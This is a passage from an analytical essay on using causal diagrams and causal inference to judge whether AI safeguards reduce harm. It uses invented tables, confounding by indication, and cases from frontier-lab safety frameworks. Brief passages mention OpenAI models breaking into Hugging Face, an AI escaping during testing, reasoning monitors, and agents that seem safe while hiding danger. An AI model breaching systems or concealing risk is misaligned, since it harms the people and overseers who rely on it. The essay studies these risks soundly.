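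The statistician Philip Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, favours diagrams that make the assumption explicit by adding a node for the intervention. For the filter, this node would have three settings: "developers decide", "filter imposed" and "filter forbidden". Its only arrow goes to the filter. The missing arrow from the intervention to harm represents the modularity assumption, which a regulator can check by imposing the filter somewhere. Among equally capable models with the filter, harm should be as common when the regulator imposes it as it was when developers decided whether to use it. If it isn't, either the regulator's order does something besides switching on the filter or the diagram is missing a common cause. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Dawid, considers Dawid's approach compatible with ordinary causal diagrams in many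 respects.

### What data can test

An analyst can check each missing arrow against data, at least if the relevant variables have been measured. In the six-variable diagram, the test score and recorded incidents should be unrelated among models with equal capability and the same safety measure. If the low-scoring models in such a group have more incidents, the diagram is wrong, perhaps because it omits that careful developers get better scores and also vet their customers. The check doesn't show which arrow or common cause is missing, and two errors can hide each other. For instance, high-scoring models might also have more customers, and the extra customers might increase incidents by as much as vetting reduces them.

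A diagram that passes every check may still be wrong, because different diagrams can imply exactly the same independences. Here are 100 invented models:

| | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety measure | 12 of 40 caused harm | 3 of 10 caused harm |
| Without it | 1 of 10 caused harm | 4 of 40 caused harm |

Overall, 20% of the models caused harm. Among models with the measure the figure is 30% whatever their capability, and among models without it the figure is 10% whatever their capability. So capability and harm are independent once we hold the measure fixed. At least three stories fit this:

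- Capability → safety measure → harm. Developers put the measure on their most capable models, and the measure makes things worse, perhaps because users rely on it too much.
- Capability ← safety measure → harm. The measure makes things worse, and it also leads developers to release more capable models than they otherwise would.
- Capability ← safety measure ← harm. Developers adopt the measure after their models cause harm, and having it makes them willing to release more capable ones. The measure has no effect on the harm in the table, which came first.

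These diagrams are "Markov equivalent", meaning that no test of independence can tell them apart, even with unlimited data. They lead to different predictions about interventions:

| Diagram | Models causing harm if all had the measure | Models causing harm if all had high capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → safety measure → harm | 30% | 26% |
| Capability ← safety measure → harm | 30% | 20% |
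| Capability ← safety measure ← harm | 20% | 20% |

A regulator who believed either of the first two rows would ban the measure, and one who believed the last would see no reason to. The dates of the incidents would settle that dispute, but they aren't in the table. Wang and colleagues note that assumptions about the mathematical form of the effects can also distinguish equivalent diagrams.

The table is evidence against some diagrams. It shows that 26% of the high-capability models caused harm, compared with 14% of the others. If capability and harm were both causes of the safety measure and had no other connection, they would be unrelated across all 100 models.

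Some researchers go further and try to construct the diagram itself from independences in observational data. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), Dawid objected that this needed more justification than it usually got, and he wanted a clean separation between formal causal language and intuitive causal assumptions. In all three stories, for example, the arrows summarise the same independence, and anyone who reads them as causes adds an assumption that didn't come from the data.

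Learning a diagram from data also requires that effects along different paths don't cancel, a condition called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues report that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows are random, but that near-cancellation can be fairly common. In AI the strengths aren't random. If developers succeed in adding just enough filtering to keep harm at the level they tolerate, capability and harm will be unrelated in the data. An algorithm that tests for independence might then leave out the arrow from capability to harm.

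### Feedback between incidents and safety measures

Incidents prompt safety measures, and safety measures give developers the confidence to release stronger models, which can cause new incidents. Giving each variable a date turns this loop into a branching chain. Harm in year 1 affects the safety measure in year 2, and the measure in year 1 affects capability in year 2. Both the measure and capability in year 2 then affect harm in that year.

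Each record has to cover a period shorter than the time people take to react. Suppose a developer adds a filter in April because of an incident in March, and the filter prevents another incident in May. In yearly records, the filter and the number of incidents affect each other within the same row, so neither direction for the arrow is right. Monthly records would solve this, if they exist.

Dating the variables removes loops from the diagram, but ordinary adjustment may still give the wrong answer. In another invented example, developers toss a coin in year 1 to decide which models get a safety measure. Of the models with the measure, 20% have an incident that year, compared with 60% of those without it. In year 2, developers put the measure on 90% of the models that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't, regardless of the coin toss. Without the measure in year 2, the risk of serious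 harm that year is 40% for models that had an incident and 10% for the others, because criminals return to models that have worked for them. The measure halves both risks. How much lower would harm in year 2 be if every model had the measure in both years rather than in neither?

The year-1 incident is a confounder for the year-2 measure, because it prompts the measure and also predicts harm. That is a reason to adjust for it. It is also a mediator for the year-1 measure, which works by preventing incidents, and that is a reason not to. Both choices give the wrong answer:

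| Method | Measure in both years | Measure in neither year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 15.4% | 14.3% | +1.1 points |
| Ordinary adjustment for incidents | 11% | 22% | −11 points |
| g-formula | 8% | 28% | −20 points |

Without adjustment, the measure looks slightly harmful because most models that received it twice had an incident. Ordinary adjustment shows only about half the benefit because it compares models as if the year-1 measure hadn't changed how many of them had incidents.

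The correct answer comes from the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986:

P(h | do(s₁, s₂)) = Σₗ P(h | s₁, l, s₂) P(l | s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the settings of the measure in years 1 and 2, h is harm in year 2, and l records whether there was an incident in year 1. The formula weights by P(l | s₁), the share of models with that year-1 setting that had an incident, whereas ordinary adjustment weights by P(l), the share of all models that had one. With the measure in both years, the formula gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. With the measure in neither year, it gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%.

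The g-formula is one of a family of techniques called g-methods. Another, inverse probability weighting, gets the same result by counting each model more heavily the less likely it was to get the treatment it got. Only one in ten models with an incident went without the measure in year 2, so each model that went without it after an incident counts ten times. Daniel and colleagues observe that standard analyses assume the exposure and the confounder don't feed back into each other, and that g-methods came about because researchers who wrote that assumption down found it implausible.

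Capability can play the same double role as the incidents. If the year-1 measure leads a developer to release a stronger model in year 2, that model may prompt further measures and also cause more harm. An analyst who simply held year-2 capability fixed would miss the harm from a release that the first measure made possible.

G-methods still need the other assumptions. In every period, the analyst has to record whatever affects both the later safety measure and later harm. Some models that had an incident must also have gone without the measure. If developers always add the measure after a serious incident, no such models exist, and weighting can't make up for their absence.

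### Diagrams drawn from judgement alone

People also draw causal diagrams of events that have never happened. In 2020 Michael Aird drew several for Convergence Analysis, a research group, to map the routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His basic diagram is a chain in which someone develops hazardous information, it spreads, someone uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse becomes permanent or leads to extinction.

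Aird then added arrows that skip steps. The scientists who develop a pathogen could release it themselves, without the information spreading. A laboratory accident could cause the harmful event without any deliberate use. Some events could cause extinction directly, without a period of collapse first. He warned that ignoring these routes could badly distort both estimates of risk and attempts to reduce it. An AI system that escaped during testing would follow the laboratory-accident route, so a filter the developer adds at release would come too late.

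The diagrams group interventions into prevention, mitigation and improving the odds of recovery, and also have green arrows from each type to the steps it targets. Examples of prevention include laboratory security and promoting caution among leading AI companies. In a strict causal diagram, an arrow can't point at another arrow, so if better security makes dangerous research less likely to lead to an accident, the diagram has to show both the research and the security as causes of the accident.

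Such diagrams are useful as checklists. Somebody who funds only seed banks, which help societies recover from a collapse, can see which catastrophes a seed bank wouldn't help with. But a green arrow only records what an intervention is intended to do, not whether it works or how well. Nobody can check a missing arrow either, since there are no existential catastrophes to compare. Aird says that he didn't design the diagrams to capture feedback loops, interactions between risks or numerical estimates. He thought they could be a starting point for a numerical model, but the numbers in such a model would still be somebody's judgement.

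The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2021) mapped the hypotheses and disagreements behind different views of AI risk. Such a map can help two researchers find where they disagree, but its arrows don't all stand for causes. For example, the history of human evolution may change how fast we expect AI to improve without affecting how fast it does. An expression such as do(X = x) has no useful meaning for an arrow from evidence to a belief.

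### Objections from epidemiology and economics

Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG*, object that their fellow epidemiologists treat causal diagrams as the only respectable way to infer causes. They give the example of pellagra, a disease common in orphanages in the American South in the early twentieth century. Some doctors thought infected children brought it in, and others blamed contaminated food. Joseph Goldberger worked out that the children were ill because their food lacked something, later found to be vitamin B3. Krieger and Davey Smith argue that the rival theories used the same variables with the arrows reversed, and that no diagram could have shown which was right or suggested Goldberger's idea.

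Daniel and colleagues replied by drawing the diagram. They didn't need to reverse any arrows, because nobody would think that infection put children in orphanages. Poverty could have caused both orphanage residence and the disease, while contaminated food and missing vitamins were different mediators between the two, so all the theories fit into one diagram. They agreed that Goldberger couldn't have learned from the diagram what to put in it, and said that nobody had claimed otherwise. Pearl (2018) went further in *Comments on "The Tale Wagged by the DAG"*, writing that it would be a disaster if models could produce information that the modeller hadn't intended.

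Daniel and colleagues make the stronger argument about how to draw pellagra, but the concession matters in practice. Someone who studies AI harm by looking only at what models tell people will draw arrows from dangerous answers to harm. If some people are harmed because a model refused to answer a medical question, the diagram will be missing a path, and the analyst will see nothing in it that suggests looking for one.

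Krieger and Davey Smith also point out that one diagram can stand for different explanations. Among babies with low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die than those whose mothers didn't. A common explanation is that birthweight is a collider. If a baby is small and its mother didn't smoke, something else made it small, and that may be more dangerous than smoking. The diagram is the same whether the other cause is malnutrition or a genetic accident at conception. Daniel and colleagues answer that these are more and less detailed versions of one explanation. They are right if the goal is to estimate the effect of smoking, but someone trying to save the babies would need to know what the other cause was.

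Krieger and Davey Smith prefer to combine studies whose biases are unrelated and infer the best explanation from all of them. Pearl replied that proponents of inference to the best explanation have never defined "best" or "explanation" precisely enough to use, and that combining results from different populations itself requires causal diagrams. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a researcher can draw a diagram for each study and still want several studies.

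Economists have mostly ignored causal diagrams. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, thinks they should have had more influence and recommends them for problems with many variables. But he complains that the leading books about them contain only toy models and no substantive empirical examples. They offer answers to people who already know how the world works, but very little help to people trying to learn how it works. By contrast, economists quickly adopted methods such as synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison case from several real ones, because each came with detailed examples of its benefits.

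Imbens also notes that some useful assumptions are hard to express in a diagram. One is monotonicity, which for a filter could mean that it never makes anyone worse off. This can be written in a line of algebra, but an arrow from the filter to harm looks the same whether or not the assumption is true. Pearl criticized economists in his 2018 comment, writing that their choice of variables to adjust for was still "a black magic" and that they had no way to find the testable implications of their assumptions.

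Health researchers use these diagrams, but often carelessly. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using one. Only 62% made a diagram available, and only 21% stated which causal effect they were trying to estimate. About half reported which variables the diagram required them to adjust for, and 68% gave a main result that adjusted for different variables or didn't make clear which ones it adjusted for.

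The typical diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables allow up to 66 arrows, so such a diagram leaves out 37 and assumes that those direct effects are zero. Yet only 8 of the 144 available diagrams came with a citation for even one arrow, and none of the 234 studies reported checking its diagram against its data. Tennant and colleagues still think the diagrams are worth drawing because they expose assumptions to criticism, though this works only when readers can see the diagram.

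When experts disagree about an arrow, Bulbulia recommends publishing several diagrams and doing a separate analysis for each. For an output filter, one diagram might have an arrow from the safety score to model use and another might leave it out. If both analyses show that the filter reduces harm by a similar amount, the disagreement doesn't matter for the decision. If they don't, the most useful next step would be finding out whether customers choose models by their scores.

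## Capability as a common cause of safety measures and harm

Unlike many arrows in the diagram, the one from capability to the safety measure is hard to dispute, because the biggest AI developers have published policies that create it. They test what a new model can do and add stronger safety measures if it is dangerous enough. Medical researchers face the same kind of confounding, because doctors give treatments to the patients who need them most.

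### Confounding by indication

Doctors call the reason for giving a treatment its indication. If the indication also affects the outcome, it is a confounder, a problem epidemiologists have called confounding by indication for more than forty years. For example, surgeons often perform caesareans because the mother is already in danger, for instance from severe pre-eclampsia, a complication that involves very high blood pressure. In one period, the UK's Confidential Enquiry into Maternal Deaths counted 17.2 deaths per 100,000 caesarean births and 4.8 per 100,000 vaginal births. These rates make the operation look more than three times as deadly, but the enquiry's reviewers found that in most of the deaths after caesareans, a serious complication had made the operation necessary.

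The bias is common. According to *Confounding by indication*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, Remschmidt and colleagues found some form of it in 17 of 23 observational studies of the influenza vaccine. In the studies of deaths from any cause, adjusting for factors such as age and other illnesses increased the vaccine's apparent benefit by 12%. They also described an opposite error, healthy vaccinee bias, in which the people who get vaccinated are already healthier, which makes the vaccine look more effective than it is.

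Comparisons of AI models with and without filters can be biased in either direction. Filters look less effective than they are when a developer applies them only to its most dangerous model. If a careful developer filters every model and also vets its customers, filters look more effective than they are, because the vetting reduces harm too. These biases partly cancel, so an analyst who corrects for only one can end up with a less accurate estimate than before.

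Confounding by indication is worst when researchers study a treatment's intended effect. A severe infection is a reason to give penicillin and also a cause of death, but it doesn't make anyone allergic to penicillin, so researchers can count allergic reactions without worrying much about this bias. For the same reason, deployment records are probably a better guide to how often a filter refuses harmless requests than to how much harm it prevents. A model's ability to write malware may be why the developer installed the filter, but it has little to do with how many nurses ask about drug doses. Estimates from these records could therefore be fairly accurate for a safety measure's side effects but badly biased for its benefits.

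### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has two capability thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open up new ones. OpenAI commits to not deploying a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

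OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In the same paper, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and alert staff who can interrupt risky actions.

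OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections because of the model's cyber capabilities. It gave only a small group access to the most powerful cyber functions. OpenAI conceded that this limit would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

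In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It rated the model Critical and gave it to selected customers it had vetted, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to every customer in the same access programme. The more capable model had the tighter restrictions, as the policy intends.

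Anthropic used a similar rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it hadn't established that it was. OpenAI described Astra the same way in August.

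The details of these rules change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and for the access people have to it. The safeguards now explicitly depend on access as well as capability. Safeguards also take computing power, which gives developers a reason not to protect every model equally. Constantin put the overhead of Astra's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and few developers would want to use that much on a weak model.

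### What adjustment does to the numbers

Here are 2,000 invented deployments, each of which is one customer's installation of a model. Developers have put a safeguard on most of the high-capability ones and few of the others:

| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 180 of 900 caused harm (20%) | 40 of 100 caused harm (40%) |
| Low capability | 2 of 100 caused harm (2%) | 36 of 900 caused harm (4%) |
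| All deployments | 182 of 1,000 caused harm (18.2%) | 76 of 1,000 caused harm (7.6%) |

The safeguard halves the risk of harm at both levels of capability, but in the bottom row the risk is more than twice as high with the safeguard as without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because 90% of the deployments with the safeguard are high-capability, compared with 10% of those without it.

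The adjustment formula gives each level of capability the same weight in both columns. Half of all deployments are high-capability, so the results are

P(harm | do(safeguard)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

P(harm | do(no safeguard)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%

The adjusted figures are right if capability affects the decision to use the safeguard. But suppose the safeguard came first and made customers confident enough to install a stronger model. Capability would then be a mediator, and the unadjusted comparison of 18.2% with 7.6% would correctly estimate the total effect. Requiring the safeguard everywhere would raise harm, because most customers would respond by switching to the stronger model. The table is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to choose between the figures based on the direction of the arrow between capability and the safeguard in the diagram.

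Regulators can't answer every policy question directly from the adjusted figures. If the first story is true, the 2,000 deployments currently cause 258 cases of harm. They would cause 220 if all of them had the safeguard and 440 if none did. Making the safeguard compulsory would therefore prevent only 38 cases, because developers already use it where it matters most, while banning it would add 182. Somebody who saw only the small benefit of the new requirement might wrongly conclude that the safeguard itself prevents little harm.

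### When every capable model has the safeguard

The calculation depends on the 100 high-capability deployments without the safeguard and the 100 low-capability deployments with it. If developers instead followed a strict rule of using the safeguard in all 1,000 high-capability deployments and none of the low-capability ones, the harm rates would be 20% and 4%, respectively. Two of the table's four cells would be empty, and the formula can't be calculated without a number from each of them. Statisticians call this problem a lack of overlap, also known as a lack of positivity.

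Write x for the share of low-capability deployments that would cause harm if they had the safeguard, and y for the share of high-capability deployments that would cause harm without it. Then

P(harm | do(safeguard)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × x

P(harm | do(no safeguard)) = 0.5 × y + 0.5 × 4%

Nobody has observed x or y, but both must lie between 0% and 100%. The safeguard looks best if x is 0% and y is 100%. Harm is then 10% with the safeguard and 52% without it, an effect of −0.42. It looks worst if x is 100% and y is 0%. Harm is then 60% with the safeguard and 2% without it, an effect of +0.58. The true effect could be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.58.

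The economist Charles Manski published worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, credit him, Robins and Pearl with showing that data without interventions can yield useful bounds even when the process that produced the data is unknown. Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The records halve that range, but worst-case bounds for a yes-or-no safeguard and a yes-or-no harm are always exactly 1 wide and always include zero, so they never show whether the safeguard helps. Records from more deployments under the same rule would not narrow them.

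Assumptions can narrow the range:

| What the analyst assumes | Possible effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.42 to +0.58 |
| With or without the safeguard, high-capability deployments are at least as risky as low-capability ones | −0.42 to +0.16 |
| The safeguard doesn't raise the risk at either level of capability | −0.42 to 0 |
| The same, and at most half of high-capability deployments would cause harm without the safeguard | −0.17 to 0 |

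The assumption about capability in the second row is fairly easy to believe, and it removes most of the range in which the safeguard is harmful. It means that x is at most 20% and y is at least 4%, so the upper limit is +0.16. This is the unadjusted difference, so the simple comparison that looked bad for the safeguard is the worst case. The assumption in the third row is less useful, because whether the safeguard raises the risk is much of what the analyst wanted to find out.

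If capability is a score with many levels, statistical software will usually produce a precise estimate even without overlap. It extends the trend among the weaker, unprotected models to the capable ones, where there are no unprotected models to check it against. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the trend, and assuming a straight line instead of a curve may reverse the answer.

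Bellot and colleagues study the related problem of predicting an AI agent's decisions in conditions where nobody has observed it. In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and its past behaviour shows only that its preference for one over the other lies between −0.4 and +0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so an observer can't rule out either choice. They also note that their positivity assumption excludes records of an agent that follows a fully deterministic policy. A developer who applies a safeguard rule without exceptions creates this kind of record.

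### Exceptions to the rule

OpenAI makes exceptions through its Daybreak programme, which gives cybersecurity defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. One tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), while ordinary users get the model with safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Because both groups use the same model, its capability can't explain a difference in harm between them.

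The type of user can, though, because defenders presumably have much less interest in attacking anyone than the general public does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardrails halve the risk for everyone. Ordinary users cause 6 cases of harm per million with the guardrails and would cause 12 without them, while defenders cause 1 per million without them. If an analyst simply compared the two groups, the guardrails would appear to make harm six times as common. The analyst would need to compare ordinary users and defenders with similar intentions, who would be hard to find because OpenAI designed the programme to separate the two groups.

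Besides switching off a filter, the programme offers a different model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a second tier with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be better at some cybersecurity tasks and to refuse fewer of them. Comparing its users with ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol would mix up differences in the users, the refusals and the model's ability.

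To avoid confounding by indication, epidemiologists sometimes study people who took the same drug for different reasons. Catalog of Bias gives the example of proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. People who took them had more oesophageal cancer, but some of the conditions doctors prescribe them for also raise the risk of this cancer. Brusselaers and colleagues therefore looked separately at patients whose condition raised the risk, lowered it, or had no known connection with it. Cancer was more common than expected in all three groups, which suggests that the drugs were responsible.

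Researchers could do the same for an output filter if developers installed it for several reasons. Some might install it because a model had crossed a capability threshold, some because a hospital demanded it and some because a law required it. If filtered models caused less harm than comparable unfiltered ones whichever reason applied, capability would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. Hospitals' demands would also put filters on some weak models, which would have none if developers filtered only models above the threshold.

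Developers can also try to fill the empty cells by testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later tested the production safeguards it had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, Axios reported. This evidence covers one incident, comes from the company responsible for it, and depends on how closely the tests resembled what happened. But it directly addresses how the same capable model behaves with and without the safeguards, which deployment records don't show.

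### Comparing models on either side of a threshold

Sometimes researchers can estimate an effect even when a strict rule has eliminated overlap. For example, a school might give a scholarship to every pupil who scores at least 80 in an exam. Pupils with 79 and 81 points are nearly the same apart from the scholarship, so if later earnings jump at 80, the scholarship is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works without any low-scoring pupils who got scholarships, as long as earnings would rise smoothly around 80 points if nobody got a scholarship, and likewise if everybody did.

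Models just below a capability threshold should be about as dangerous as models just above it, as this method requires. However, AI developers have released very few models close to their thresholds, whereas a school may have hundreds of pupils close to its cutoff. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to *Path to Astra*, and first designated one as Critical that September. Counting deployments instead of models doesn't help much, because a thousand deployments of the same model all have the same capability and fall on the same side of the threshold.

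In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and, on the same day, the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without them. The two models were close to a matched pair, but they also differed in price and presumably in who used them. With only one model in each group, nobody can separate the effect of the safeguards from the effects of these differences. The safeguards mainly targeted weapons that could kill many people, and attacks with such weapons are so rare that even a perfect comparison would probably have found none with either model.

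People also decide which side of the threshold a model is on, using judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra in August on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Under its framework, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. This may well be better than relying on a single test, but it invalidates the comparison between models on either side of the threshold. If the headteacher could give the scholarship to any pupil with 79 points who seemed promising, pupils with and without scholarships would differ in promise, which affects earnings. Similarly, if experts push the more worrying of two similar models over the threshold, the models will differ in exactly the dangers that the benchmarks missed.

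A fixed numerical threshold would solve the problem of judgement, but a developer who wanted to avoid the safeguards could train a model to score just below it. The models on either side would then differ in how much their developers cared about safety. An analyst could look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, but there are far too few models to detect one.

The jump at a threshold would also combine the effects of several measures. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stronger refusal training, more monitoring, stricter isolation during testing and limits on access within a few weeks. A drop in harm at the Critical threshold would be evidence for the package as a whole, but wouldn't show whether the restriction on defenders had been necessary. The evidence would also apply only to models near the threshold, while people worry most about models far above it.

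### When capability is badly measured

The analyst in the worked example knows every model's capability exactly, but real analysts have only imperfect measures of it, such as benchmark scores.

An unmeasured common cause isn't always a problem. *All the DAGs from Hernan and Robins' Causal Inference Book* (2019), an online collection of diagrams, includes one about aspirin and strokes. Doctors give aspirin to people with heart disease, who are also at greater risk of a stroke. Atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, contributes to both heart disease and strokes, and nobody has measured it. Adjusting for heart disease is still enough to estimate aspirin's effect on strokes, because atherosclerosis influences the doctor's decision only through heart disease.

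With AI, the corresponding path would be safeguard ← developer's assessment ← true capability → harm. If developers choose safeguards based only on their own assessment of a model, an analyst who adjusts for that assessment closes the path, even if the assessment is wrong about some models. The analyst therefore needs to know what developers believed about a model when they chose its safeguards, more than what the model could do. Publishing those assessments in full would help outside researchers more than another public benchmark.

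Usually an outsider knows less than the developers did. In the worked example, suppose developers know which deployments are high-capability, but the analyst's benchmark puts some in the wrong group. The errors are equally common in all four cells of the table and have nothing to do with whether harm occurred. Adjusting for the benchmark result then gives these figures:

| Deployments in the wrong group | Harm with the safeguard | Harm without it | Apparent effect |
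|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 22.0% | −11.0 points |
| 5% | 13.8% | 16.3% | −2.5 points |
| 10% | 15.4% | 13.2% | +2.2 points |
| 20% | 17.0% | 10.0% | +7.0 points |

If an analyst puts just one deployment in ten in the wrong capability group, a safeguard that halves the risk looks harmful even after the analyst adjusts for capability. This happens because few low-capability deployments have the safeguard, so at this error rate half of the protected deployments counted as low-capability are really high-capability.

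An analyst who can't measure a confounder any better can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. A common way to do this is the E-value of Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding. As *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it, the E-value is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the observed association entirely. For a risk ratio RR, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, it is

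E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort the risk ratio. If the confounder is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of harm by *b*, it can distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* and *b* both equal to E and this limit equal to RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives the formula.

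If the adjusted risk with a safeguard is half the risk without it, the risk ratio is 0.5. The E-value formula uses the inverse of ratios below 1, here 2, so E = 2 + √2 = 3.41. Careful vetting of customers, for example, could explain the whole benefit if it was 3.41 times as common among protected deployments and cut the risk of harm by a factor of 3.41. If vetting was ten times as common among protected deployments, it would only have to cut the risk by a factor of 2.25.

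The main criticism of the E-value is that it gives no information about whether such a confounder exists. It is only the risk ratio in another form, so a study with a strong result gets a high E-value even if its control for confounding was poor. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes the related point that the E-value doesn't correct for unmeasured confounding.

A high E-value can mislead readers into concluding that a safeguard is dangerous when a strong confounder could explain the association. In the worked example, the unadjusted rate of harm is 18.2% with the safeguard and 7.6% without it, a risk ratio of 2.39, so the E-value is 4.2. But high capability is nine times as common among deployments with the safeguard and multiplies the risk by ten. It could distort the risk ratio by a factor of up to 9 × 10 / 18 = 5, which is enough to make a halving of the risk look like more than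 a doubling.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name the specific confounders they worry about and compare the E-value with the strength of the variables they did measure. It also recommends reporting an E-value for the confidence interval. If the risk ratio of 0.5 had an interval from 0.3 to 0.8, the E-value for the end closest to no effect would be only 1.81.

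The likely direction of the bias also matters, and the E-value doesn't account for it. Developers put safeguards on their more dangerous models, so poor measurement of capability will usually make safeguards look less effective than they are. If a safeguard appears to halve harm despite a crude measure of capability, errors in that measure are an unlikely explanation. A better reason to doubt the result would be a confounder that makes safeguards look more effective than they are, such as developers' caution, which can lead them both to add safeguards and to vet their customers.

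## Safety measures that also change capability, use and risk-taking

Developers choose safeguards based on what a model can do, but a safeguard also changes what they do next. They may sell the model to more customers, or feel safe enough to build a stronger one. Use and later capability are then mediators between the safety measure and harm, so adjusting for them removes part of the measure's effect from the estimate.

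### Total and direct effects

The invented model from earlier has 10 million uses a month and 4 cases of harm per million uses. Suppose its developer adds a safeguard that cuts the rate to 1 per million, and then considers a wider release acceptable. If use rises to 50 million a month, total harm rises from 40 cases a month to 50.

The total effect of the safeguard is the difference it makes when everything downstream of it is free to respond:

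E(H | do(safeguard)) − E(H | do(no safeguard)) = 50 − 40 = +10

Here H is the number of cases and E means the average. The controlled direct effect is the difference when somebody also fixes use at some level, say u million:

E(H | do(safeguard, u)) − E(H | do(no safeguard, u)) = 1u − 4u = −3u

With use held fixed, the safeguard's direct effect is 30 fewer cases at 10 million uses and 150 fewer at 50 million. If a regulator requires the safeguard but lets the developer decide the size of the release, the result will be the total effect, 10 more cases. If the regulator also caps use at 10 million, the result will be the direct effect, 30 fewer cases. Policymakers usually have the first kind of rule in mind, so an analyst who held use fixed would tell them that the safeguard reduces cases when it would increase them.

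How much of the total effect is due to the increase in use depends on whether we change use or the rate first, because the two multiply each other. If we lower the rate first and then raise use, harm changes by −30 and then +40. If we raise use first, it changes by +160 and then −150. The total is +10 in both cases.

The safeguard cuts harm per use to a quarter, so total harm stays the same if use rises fourfold, to 40 million. A safeguard that prevented 90% of the harm per use would still lower total harm if use rose ninefold.

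The example leaves out any benefit from the extra 40 million uses, which might easily outweigh 10 more cases of harm. It also leaves out where those uses came from. If people would otherwise have used a rival model that causes 4 cases per million uses, every million uses that move to the safer model prevent 3 cases. Without the safeguard, the two models together would cause 40 cases, plus 4 for every million uses that stayed with the rival. The safeguard therefore reduces the combined total if more than 2.5 million of the 40 million extra uses came from the rival.

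Direct effects are also harder to estimate than total effects. Randomly assigning the safeguard to models prevents confounding of the total effect, but it doesn't randomize how much people use each model. In another invented example, the safeguard does nothing, half of all models are popular with criminals, and a model becomes widely used if it has the safeguard or is popular with criminals. Models popular with criminals cause 10 cases per million uses and the others cause 2, so the average is 6 with or without the safeguard. Among widely used models, those with the safeguard still average 6, but those without it average 10 because all of them are popular with criminals. Use is a collider here, and holding it fixed makes a useless safeguard seem to prevent 4 cases per million uses.

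How strongly use responds to safety is an empirical question, but there are good reasons to draw an arrow from safety to use. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that people might adjust how they use a system to how safe it is. He points to the crashes of the 737 MAX, which cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He therefore worries more about AI agents that behave well enough to be attractive than about agents that misbehave so often that nobody wants them. A measure that fixes only the visible failures could thus increase use a lot while leaving the hidden danger unchanged.

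### Safety research that raises capability

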